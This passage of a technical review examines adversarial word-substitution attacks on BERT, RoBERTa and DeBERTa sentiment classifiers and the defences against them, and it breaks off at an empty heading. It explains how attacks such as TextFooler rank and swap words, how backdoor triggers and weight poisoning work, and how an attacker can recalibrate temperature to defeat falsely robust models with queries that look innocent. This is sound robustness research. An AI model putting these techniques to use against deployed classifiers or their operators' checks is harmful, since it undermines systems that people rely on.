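A classifier may have learned a word in pretraining, but if the word is rare in the fine-tuning data, few labelled reviews have corrected how it affects the output. In Hauser and colleagues' Yelp experiments, TextFooler's replacements were far rarer in the training data than the original words. A misspelling can be even less familiar, because BERT may split it into pieces that never appeared together in training.

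Replacing words with rarer ones doesn't do much damage by itself. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared attacks on RoBERTa with random replacement by dictionary synonyms. On SST-2, random replacement swapped words with about 220 training occurrences for words with about 8 (averaged on a log scale), but accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 87.2%. The PWWS attack swapped words with about 120 occurrences for words with about 18, and accuracy fell to 57.4%. PWWS did far more harm with more common replacements because it chose them by their effect on the classifier.

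When Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the original word, the attacks became much weaker. The restriction also left fewer candidate replacements, so this result doesn't show that the attacks had worked because the replacements were rare. But without the restriction, the difference in frequency between original and replacement words is large enough for a detector to use.

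Familiar words can also form unfamiliar combinations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, measured this with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. If φ(g) is the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the training data, the average frequency for a text of L words is

Φₙ(x) = (φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_(L−n+1))) / (L − n + 1)

Across six attacks, three kinds of network and two datasets, 91% of the adversarial examples had a lower average word frequency than the original text, and 94% had a lower average frequency of word pairs. In one example, "stunning" replaced "impressed". "Stunning" was the more common word in the training data, with 22 occurrences compared with 6, but the new word pairs had never occurred there, while the two pairs containing "impressed" had occurred once and four times.

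Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on mixtures of synonyms weighted towards rare word pairs. With BERT on IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 36.2% to 67.5%, compared with 65.0% when gradients were used to choose the most harmful mixtures. Accuracy on clean text fell slightly, from 94.1% to 93.3%. The rare-word explanation predicts this result, but some or all of the gain could have come from seeing more synonyms of any kind, rather than rare combinations in particular.

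The hand-written attacks are the best evidence that unfamiliar words aren't necessary to flip a prediction. On average, the words people replaced were only about 1.8 times as common as their replacements, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. This comparison covers only texts that other workers had judged to keep their sentiment. People needed about 11 queries per attack, while one automated method took 140,000. The rare-word explanation would be seriously weakened if an automated attack limited to common words and word pairs did just as well with as many candidates to choose from.

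A broader explanation is that adversarial texts fall outside the region where the embeddings of natural text lie, called the data manifold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds a detector on this idea. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained a generative network to imitate the embeddings of ordinary reviews. Before classifying a text, their program replaces its embedding with the closest of several that the network has generated. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB rose from 2.3% to 44.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This suggests that the attack had pushed embeddings out of the usual region. However, the program generates its candidates at random, which makes the classifier's scores noisier, and this noise could also explain the gain by hindering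 the attack's search.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, argue that some adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes within the familiar region. Attacks flipped more than 89.7% of BERT's IMDB predictions by changing 4.5 words on average. But when Yang and colleagues changed words at random, BERT classified more than 90% of the altered texts correctly in over 90% of the sets they examined. They couldn't test every combination of changes, so they estimated these rates from random samples. By their formula, 738 samples are enough to estimate a rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many combinations there are.

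### Forgetting what pretraining taught

Pretraining may give BERT similar representations of "superb" and "excellent". Fine-tuning then changes all the weights to fit a much smaller set of labelled reviews, and nothing in its loss preserves that similarity. If the representations become less similar, swapping one word for the other could change the prediction.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, studied how adversarial training, which includes altered texts in the training data, makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining. They argue that it causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because the altered texts are unlike the pretraining data and the training takes longer. In their IMDB experiments, the weights moved steadily further from their pretrained values during training, and they ended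 up further away when the loss put more emphasis on robustness.

Their remedy, RIFT, rewards the classifier for keeping information from pretraining. Let S be the features that the classifier extracts from a review, T the features that the original pretrained model extracts, and Y the label. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. RIFT tries to maximise

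I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

The first term measures how well the features predict the label, and the usual cross-entropy loss takes care of it. The second measures how much S reveals about T among reviews with the same label. Dong and colleagues can't compute this directly, so they train the classifier to match its features for an altered review i with the pretrained model's features for the unaltered version. With f as a learned matching score, the loss is

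−log( exp f(sᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, tⱼ) )

where the sum runs over a batch of reviews with the same label. Suppose a batch has four reviews, the right match scores 2 and the other three score 0. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss 0.34. If the classifier had forgotten everything about the review except its sentiment, all four matches would score the same, the fraction would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39.

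The next table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The third row adds a simpler remedy, a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values.

| Training method | BERT, genetic attack | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, genetic attack | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training | 74.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
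| Adversarial training with weight penalty | 73.9% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| RIFT | 77.2% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

RIFT improves on adversarial training by about two to three points, while adversarial training adds between 18 and 37. RIFT's gain may not come entirely from retaining pretrained features, because matching the features of an altered review to those of the original also trains the classifier to ignore the alteration. BERT's clean accuracy with RIFT was 78.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning usually gives 90% or more on IMDB.

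Dong and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting. When they added the information term to ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, clean accuracy rose by only about 0.3 points. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about the side effects of adversarial training than about why an ordinary BERT classifier is easy to fool.

If forgetting were the main cause, a classifier that kept its pretrained weights should be hard to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Averaged over the three datasets and two attacks (TextFooler and A2T), attack success rates were between 49% and 56%, compared with 47% for a fully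 fine-tuned BERT. Freezing the weights clearly didn't prevent the attacks, but the added matrices can still distort the features, and these models were larger than BERT and of a different type. Training only an output layer on top of a frozen BERT would be a cleaner test.

Turbal and colleagues also studied an extra stage of fine-tuning, training each model on 12,000 texts about one kind of bias and then on 600 about another. Compared with using the 600 texts alone, this raised BERT's average attack success rate from 47% to 53% and RoBERTa's from 41% to 49%. The first stage may have overwritten useful features, and it may also have taught the models misleading cues that carried over to the second task.

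### Small changes that add up

Even if every replacement has a small effect, an attacker can choose several that all push the prediction the same way. Let m be the classifier's margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. The prediction flips when m drops below zero. If the attacker moves the embedding of token i by δᵢ, and gᵢ is the gradient of m with respect to that embedding, then for small changes

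change in m ≈ g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + … + gₙ·δₙ

Each product gᵢ·δᵢ is at least −‖gᵢ‖‖δᵢ‖, where the double bars mean the length of a vector. It reaches this limit only if the embedding moves in exactly the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the attacker changes at most k tokens, moves each by at most ε, and no gradient is longer than G, then to a first approximation

fall in m ≤ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖‖δᵢ‖ ≤ kεG

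Suppose a review scores 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", so its margin is 3. Four of its words have gradients of length 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can move each embedding by 1.5. The four changes can then lower the margin by at most 1.5, 1.2, 0.75 and 0.3. The first two together can lower it by only 2.7, but the first three can lower it by 3.45, which is enough to flip the prediction. Replacing a word with a real synonym rarely moves its embedding in the worst direction. If each of the four replacements had half its maximum effect, together they would lower the margin by only 1.875, and the prediction would stay the same.

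The bound is only approximate because replacing a word isn't a small change, and the gradient may differ at the new embedding. To make it exact for replacements that keep the number of tokens the same, G has to be at least as large as any gradient on the straight line between the old and new embeddings. That value is usually much larger and hard to compute.

This argument explains why BERT can withstand random replacements but not chosen ones. Suppose each replacement changes the margin by 0.3, and a random one is equally likely to raise or lower it. Sixteen chosen replacements can lower the margin by 4.8, but sixteen random ones typically shift it by only about 1.2 in either direction, because independent effects partly cancel and their typical sum grows with the square root of their number. Real random replacements probably lower the margin on average, but the gap is consistent with Yang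 and colleagues' results and with Jin and colleagues' finding that replacing randomly chosen words harmed BERT much less than the full attack did.

However, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most successful attacks on misinformation classifiers replaced a single word. The bound allows for this when one word has a large enough gradient, but then cue words or unfamiliar words explain the flip better than several changes adding up. Among examples with one to three changes, an LSTM was the easiest target, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order reversed at four or more changes, which suggests that attackers had to change more words to fool the stronger models.

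The effects of word replacements don't simply add up. When people attacked RoBERTa by hand, the first few replacements moved its confidence the most, and the effect dropped sharply after about the sixth. Earlier search experiments by Liu and colleagues also found that a replacement can become more effective after another word has changed. Measuring each replacement alone and then all of them together would show how much of the change comes from accumulation. If the separate effects added up to much less than the combined effect, interactions between words would account for most of the change.

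### Why longer reviews aren't safer

Dong and colleagues estimate that an average IMDB review has about 6¹⁰⁸ possible versions, or roughly 10⁸⁴, which corresponds to 108 replaceable words with six options each. If only one in a billion of these versions fooled the classifier, there would still be about 10⁷⁵ that did. A classifier can therefore get nearly every altered version right and still be easy to attack.

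TextFooler changed more words in an average IMDB review than in an average MR sentence, but a much smaller share of the words (6.1%, compared with 16.7%). If every word had equal influence, each word's gradient would shrink in proportion to the review's length, and an attacker would have to change the same share of words in short and long reviews. The smaller share on IMDB suggests that some words have more influence than others, and a long review gives the attacker more of these influential words to choose from. Part of the difference arises because one replacement is already 5% of a 20-word sentence.

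Length isn't the only factor, because TextFooler had to change 13.9% of the words on Yelp, where reviews are also long. Yelp's much larger training set may give BERT larger margins.

Longer reviews also offer more ways to change the sentiment itself. When two editors in Kaushik and colleagues' study reversed the sentiment of the same review, their edits overlapped by 42% on reviews of up to 50 tokens but by only 16% on those of more than 300.

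### Do larger or newer models help?

Nguyen and Luu attacked BERT and two 2019 encoders, RoBERTa and XLNet, under the same rules, changing at most 10% of the words. The table gives accuracy under attack without any defence.

| Model | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | Yelp, TextFooler | Yelp, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.3% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| RoBERTa | 1.0% | 0.1% | 20.1% | 9.0% |
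| XLNet | 2.3% | 1.4% | 14.0% | 7.2% |

The newer pretraining helped on Yelp but not on IMDB, and all three models failed on most reviews. In Dong and colleagues' IMDB tests, RoBERTa did four to five points better than BERT after ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than BERT after adversarial training, with or without RIFT.

Model size had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded in Turbal and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over the three bias datasets, attacks succeeded on 47% of texts for BERT-base and 49% for BERT-large, and on 41% for both sizes of RoBERTa. After the extra stage of fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often on the larger versions, at 51% for BERT-large compared with 53% for BERT-base, and 45% for RoBERTa-large compared with 49% for RoBERTa-base.

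*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proves that the disturbance a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, measured by the dimension of each attention head. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. BERT's base and large versions both have 64-dimensional heads, so by this measure they have the same capacity. The paper suggests that adding layers also increases capacity, but doesn't prove it.

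One test with a frozen BERT on SST-2 shifted a shortened version of the CLS vector directly, without changing any words. Accuracy fell smoothly as the shifts grew, though the test is described as a sanity check, not a validation. Another experiment gave 21 language models examples with some of the labels flipped. Sentiment was the control task because the models could rely on what they already knew about it and largely ignore the examples. Neither experiment shows that a larger encoder classifier would resist TextFooler.

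### Which explanations also predict backdoors

Backdoors follow most directly from the cue-word explanation. If an attacker inserts an unusual word into a few hundred training reviews and labels them all positive, that word predicts the label perfectly. The classifier learns to use it during fine-tuning, just as it learns to use "horror".

Such a backdoor can go unnoticed partly because its trigger is rare. Few clean reviews contain the trigger, so little in the training data contradicts the false association, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changes. But unfamiliarity alone would make the classifier's labels erratic, so it doesn't explain why the trigger consistently produces the same label.

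In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, backdoors planted in the pretrained weights still worked after the victim fine-tuned the model, even though they should have faded if fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier training. Fine-tuning can therefore leave some of what a model learned earlier almost unchanged.

Because the margin is bounded, a single token can flip a prediction if its effect is large enough. Training on poisoned data teaches the classifier to respond to the same token in almost every review, which the bound alone does not explain.

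## Training for robustness and spotting false gains

To make classifiers harder to fool, researchers have added altered reviews to the training data, shifted the embeddings during training, or changed the loss. In standard tests, one change to the loss that adds little computation beats the other methods by a wide margin. Much of its advantage may be false, because it can flatten the confidence scores that attackers use to guide their search.

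### The worst version of every review

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each review with the loss on the worst permitted version of it. Let A(x) be the set of altered texts that satisfy the constraints for review x, y the correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the loss. The aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(x′, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner step looks for the altered review that the current classifier handles worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it.

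The inner step takes fairly little compute for images, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and a program can follow the gradient. Words have no in-between values, so the program has to search. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per MR review against BERT. Running it once on all 8,530 training reviews would take about 1.4 million queries, and on IMDB's 25,000 longer reviews about 28 million. TextFooler also stops when it finds a text that flips the predicted label, which may not be the text with the highest loss. Because each search uses the model's current weights, in principle it should start again after every update.

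### Training on finished attacks

The simplest shortcut is to run an attack once, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrain the classifier. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, tested this with TextFooler and BERT. Accuracy under attack rose from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR, from 39.8% to 48.8% on SST-2 and from 12.4% to 34.2% on IMDB. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. They attribute the remaining weakness to the fixed training set, since an attacker searches for new weak points in the retrained classifier.

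Gains were smaller or absent in other tests. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, added TextFooler's texts to the MR training data. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 21.4%, but BERT's fell from 13.8% to 11.8%. BERT may not have improved because the team generated altered versions of only 10% of the data.

The benefit also depends on which attack the tester uses. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained DeBERTa on MR reviews that DeepWordBug had misspelled. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler.

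A2T, the gradient-based attack from 2021, is meant to make it practical to generate fresh examples during training by saving the queries needed to rank words. In Formento and colleagues' tests on MR, training with A2T left BERT's accuracy under TextFooler at 13.8% and raised RoBERTa's from 12.0% to 15.0%. Generating the examples also took more than five times as long as running TextFooler once on a tenth of the data.

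### Moving embeddings instead of words

A faster approach leaves the words alone and changes their embeddings, where gradients are available. PGD (projected gradient descent) adds a small shift δ to the embeddings and repeatedly updates it in the direction that raises the loss:

δ ← Π(δ + αg/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and α is the step size. The function Π shortens δ whenever it exceeds a maximum length ε. After the last step, the program trains the classifier on the shifted embeddings.

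For PGD, Wang and Lin used five steps of size 0.03, a starting shift of 0.05 and a maximum length of 1. With steps of this form, δ can't grow beyond 0.2, so the maximum never applies. Five steps plus the final weight update take six forward and backward passes, which is consistent with the 6.3-fold training time they measured on SST-2.

FreeLB saves computation by also using the gradients from the intermediate steps to update the weights. TAVAT stores a shift for each token in the vocabulary, uses it as the starting point when the token next appears, and limits each token's shift separately.

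A shifted embedding doesn't have to correspond to any word, and replacing a real word often moves the embedding further than ε allows. Formento and colleagues ran about 30 steps of FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with a larger ε, on a news item about Tiger Woods and then looked up the tokens nearest to the shifted embeddings. The phrase "lost out on the majors" became "lost partners love the majors". They found that training with this many steps made the classifier less robust.

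ASCC and DNE, two other methods, keep the embeddings closer to real words by using only mixtures of a word's synonyms:

v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

The eⱼ are the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to one. For example, a mixture might be 70% "good", 20% "fine" and 10% "decent". ASCC, which shares some authors with RIFT, uses gradients to find the most harmful weights and favours mixtures in which a few words dominate. DNE starts from random weights and classifies a review by averaging the predictions for several mixtures.

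Both methods need a list of synonyms in advance, and an attacker may use a different list. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), DNE raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.9% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.1% to 86.7%.

### Changing the loss

A defender can change the training loss instead of altering the input. The ordinary loss always falls as the classifier becomes more confident in a correct prediction, so training can keep widening the margin between the two class scores.

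Label smoothing stops this by making the target slightly uncertain. With two labels and a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the target is 90% for the correct label and 10% for the other. The loss is lowest when the classifier outputs these probabilities, which correspond to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Adversarial label smoothing assigns the spare probability to the label that the classifier considers least likely.

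Flooding-X discourages the training loss J from falling below a chosen level b by minimising

|J − b| + b

If b is 0.1 and the loss J has fallen to 0.04, this expression equals 0.16, and the optimiser can reduce it only by increasing J.

High-temperature training divides the scores by a temperature T before the softmax:

p₁ = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

At T = 1, a margin of 2.9 is enough for a probability of 95%. At T = 10 the margin has to be 29, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Wang and Lin call this method TTSO and add a variant of their own, TTSO++, which sets the temperature for each review at

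T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. (One passage in their paper says that uncertain predictions get a lower temperature, but the formula and a later passage say the opposite.) With two labels the entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and 10.35. For sentiment, TTSO++ is almost the same method as TTSO.

### A benchmark with one clear winner

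Wang and Lin compared these methods on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 and measured training time on RoBERTa relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler (TF) and TextBugger (TB), both run with the TextAttack library's default settings.

| Defence | BERT, clean | BERT, TF | BERT, TB | RoBERTa, TF | RoBERTa, TB | DeBERTa, TF | DeBERTa, TB | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
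| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 7.80% | 31.52% | 8.57% | 39.65% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 8.79% | 34.21% | 8.73% | 38.88% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 6.43% | 36.90% | 10.32% | 44.10% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 9.23% | 37.40% | 11.04% | 47.01% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 5.44% | 29.65% | 7.36% | 31.74% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 11.64% | 44.81% | 22.24% | 54.48% | 1.1 |
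| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 23.50% | 52.50% | 15.76% | 52.22% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 45.63% | 56.84% | 55.02% | 65.84% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 48.93% | 59.91% | 56.07% | 66.23% | 1.1 |

The methods that shift embeddings need the most compute and add about four points of accuracy at best under TextFooler. Label smoothing does better with almost no extra compute. TTSO and TTSO++ perform best by a wide margin with all three encoders and under both attacks, without reducing clean accuracy. They also helped BGE-M3, a newer embedding model about five times the size of BERT. Its accuracy under TextFooler was only 6.59% without a defense, the same as BERT's, and 47.61% with TTSO++.

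Small differences in the table mean little. When Wang and colleagues repeated several of the BERT tests on the same sentences, PGD scored 12.63% under TextFooler instead of 8.73%. Flooding-X scored 4.12% instead of 11.64%, which moves it from above the undefended model to below it. With BERT, TTSO and TTSO++ differ by only about 30 sentences. But noise or a change of settings is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points.

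### How extreme confidence hides the way

If deleting any single word barely changes a classifier's confidence, TextFooler cannot usefully rank the words by importance. Raina and colleagues showed that a classifier can therefore seem robust without having become any harder to fool.

Suppose a classifier gives "A charming and surprisingly funny film" a margin of 3 in favour of "positive". Deleting "film" lowers the margin to 2.8, and deleting "charming" lowers it to 2. The next table shows the probability of "positive" when the classifier divides its scores by each of three temperatures.

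| Text | Margin | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.9999999999999 | 0.50000075 |
| Without "film" | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0.9999999999993 | 0.50000070 |
| Without "charming" | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.9999999979 | 0.50000050 |

At T = 1, the importance scores are 0.010 for "film" and 0.072 for "charming", so an attacker can tell that "charming" is the word to change first. At T = 0.1, the differences between the probabilities are far smaller than the gap between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, which is about 0.00000006. All three probabilities therefore round to exactly 1, and both importance scores are zero. At T = 1,000,000, the differences are only one to four times that gap, so rounding distorts them.

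The predicted label is the same in every column because dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. Any altered review that fools the classifier at one temperature therefore fools it at all of them. In the earlier bound on how far an attacker can lower the margin, the temperature divides the margin and its gradients by the same amount, so the attacker needs exactly the same changes at any temperature.

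Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa and the MR dataset by changing only the temperature of a trained classifier. Its average confidence on clean reviews rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. Although the two versions made identical predictions, TextFooler's rankings of the words in each review had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 between them.

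### Undoing the trick

An attacker who has the classifier's raw scores can rescale them with a new temperature, search for adversarial texts on the rescaled copy, and submit those texts to the original. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of finding a suitable temperature.

The simpler one is calibration, which chooses the temperature that makes the classifier's confidence match its accuracy as well as possible. Using a set of labelled reviews, the attacker finds the T that minimises

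−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T)

where yᵢ is the correct label of review xᵢ. This needs only clean reviews, so the requests look innocent.

The second way is to run a DeepWordBug attack at a series of temperatures and pick the temperature that leaves the lowest accuracy. This takes much longer, and a service's operators could notice the many similar requests.

Calibration alone removed the false robustness gain of the overconfident version of DeBERTa. Its accuracy returned to 17.8% under TextFooler, the same as the unmodified classifier's, and to 21.6% under DeepWordBug. Calibration didn't help with an underconfident version, whose average confidence was 50.00007%, but the direct search lowered that version's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%.

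An attacker who can't see the raw scores can still recover the margin, up to a constant factor, if the service returns both probabilities without rounding them. With two labels, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ equals the margin divided by T. In the example above at T = 0.1, the probability of "negative" is about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a computer can store quite accurately.

### Robust by accident

Developers can produce this effect unintentionally. DDi-AT, a recent form of adversarial training for images, rescales every gradient to the same length before updating the weights. When Raina and colleagues adapted it to text, DeBERTa kept 56.5% of its answers on MR under TextFooler. After calibration, the model kept 18.4%, about the same as with no defence.

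The gradient rescaling was responsible, since ordinary training with rescaled gradients also made DeBERTa almost completely confident. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%, then fell to 18.8% after calibration. Rescaling probably has this effect because gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, which slows training, whereas rescaled gradients keep pushing the scores apart. With rescaling, PGD's accuracy likewise fell from 58.0% to 17.7% after calibration. Without rescaling, PGD scored 19.9% both before and after calibration, so its two-point gain was at least not due to extreme confidence.

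Attacking a different copy of the model doesn't reliably expose the problem. The DDi-AT version had an accuracy of 52.5% on texts that had fooled the ordinary DeBERTa, only slightly below its 56.5% when attacked directly.

### What remains of high-temperature training

Raina and colleagues tested TTSO, their own method, with the rescaled attack. They trained DeBERTa on MR at a temperature of T = 200 and reset it to 1 for testing. The last column is the average over three training runs.

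| Attack | Ordinary temperature, calibrated | Trained at T = 200, not calibrated | Trained at T = 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |

Some of the gain is real, since accuracy under TextFooler is still eight points higher after calibration. Without calibration, the gain appears to be 38 points. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

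Raina and colleagues suggest that the method works because larger margins put reviews further from the point where the label flips. This explanation is incomplete, because a larger margin helps only if the gradients don't grow in proportion. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

The benefit also varied between datasets. On AG News, training at T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5% with all 96,000 training texts, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% with only 10,000. If dataset size explains this difference, the method may not help on Yelp, which has 560,000 training reviews.

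### Were the benchmark's gains real?

Wang and Lin discuss the illusion of robustness and credit TTSO's success to its ability to counteract it, but they don't report rescaling the temperature before attacking or say what temperature they tested at. If they trained at T = 10 and tested at T = 1, as Raina and colleagues did, their classifiers would have had margins of around 30 and almost complete confidence, much like the T = 0.1 column in the worked example. If they kept the temperature at 10 during testing, the scores would have been in a normal range and this objection wouldn't apply.

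Raina and colleagues also trained classifiers at T = 10 and attacked them after calibration, which allows a rough comparison on MR under TextFooler.

| Model | Wang and Lin, no defence → TTSO | Gain | Raina and colleagues, T = 1 → T = 10, calibrated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% → 35.3% | 31 points | 21.0% → 25.9% | 5 points |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% → 42.4% | 36 points | 17.0% → 22.0% | 5 points |
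| DeBERTa | 9.9% → 47.8% | 38 points | 18.8% → 23.2% | 4 points |

The two sets of experiments clearly differ in some other way, because undefended BERT scored 3.9% in one and 21.0% in the other, although both used TextAttack's default settings. The results therefore don't show that exactly 26 of BERT's 31 points are false. But the pattern is the same for all three encoders, and no calibrated test of high-temperature training on MR shows a gain close to 30 points.

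The 43.27% for TTSO++ on SST-2 is best read as an upper limit, since a rescaled attack could lower it a great deal. Until someone runs that attack, the benchmark doesn't establish that TTSO++ is better than label smoothing. Label smoothing is less likely to produce a false gain of this kind because it trains the model toward a confidence of around 90%, where deleting a word still visibly changes the score. Wang and Lin could settle the question without new training by rescaling their existing classifiers and repeating the attacks.

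### Removing the dominant direction

PuRe, a method from July 2025, changes the network instead of the loss. Wang and colleagues note that the token vectors in BERT's last layer share a large component that carries little information about the label. They suspect that attackers exploit this component, so they remove it.

For a review with n tokens, let X be the matrix whose n rows are the token vectors. PuRe finds the direction v₁ that accounts for most of the size of these vectors (the first principal component) and subtracts each vector's part along it:

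X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

If a review had two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), v₁ would be (1, 0) and the new vectors would be (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the large part they shared and keeps the difference between them. PuRe then combines the tokens using a form of self-attention with no learnable weights, averages them and passes the result to the output layer. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the whole network with this step in place.

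BERT's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler and from 13.8% to 36.0% under PWWS, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Removing the component accounts for only a small part of the gain. Removal alone gave 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, while the new self-attention alone gave 16.1%.

Randomness also contributes to PuRe's measured robustness. PuRe computes v₁ with a fast, randomized approximation, so the same review can get slightly different scores each time. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% instead of 30.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to craft. If so, part of the gain is fragile, because an attacker could average several responses to get a cleaner signal. Their main experiments include neither this attack nor a rescaled temperature. The 24.5% is a better estimate of PuRe's robustness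 without noise, although a stronger attack might lower it too.

With PuRe, training takes only about 1.2 times as long as usual, and classifying a text takes about 1.1 times as long. The method helped much less with Qwen2.5, a recent generative model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier. Removing one component raised the model's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attacks from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Wang and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether PuRe would help larger ones.

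### Pulling altered and original reviews together

SemRoDe, from 2024, also works on the classifier's internal vectors, but it uses altered reviews to do so. When Formento and colleagues plotted the vectors for original and altered reviews, the altered ones formed clusters of their own. They reasoned that the output layer fails on these clusters because it has learned only from the originals, and added a penalty for the distance between the two groups:

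loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance that worked best was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity function k(u, v), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If b and b′ are vectors of random original reviews and a and a′ are vectors of random altered ones, then

MMD² = E[k(b, b′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(b, a)]

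When the two groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. If each group sat at a single point and the similarity between those points were 0.2, the result would be 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy under attack on MR. The last two rows use the same method with altered reviews from different attacks.

| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
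| Ordinary | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler's texts added to the data | 11.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 4.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 16.4% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler's texts | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS's texts | 38.2% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 28.2% |

SemRoDe did about equally well against TextFooler whether it trained on texts from TextFooler or from PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a different source. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The choice of distance measure mattered a great deal, since accuracy under TextFooler was only 8.0% with a plain L2 distance, lower than with ordinary training. SemRoDe took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to generate the altered reviews, while FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long.

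Formento and colleagues ran all four attacks with the same kind of greedy search, the same similarity threshold and up to 50 candidates per word. The results therefore show that SemRoDe copes with unfamiliar synonyms, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of search. Every attack also relied on confidence scores, and the main comparison doesn't include a rescaled temperature. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 reviews. The margin of error would then be about four points, which is much smaller than the gains.

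### Testing a claimed gain

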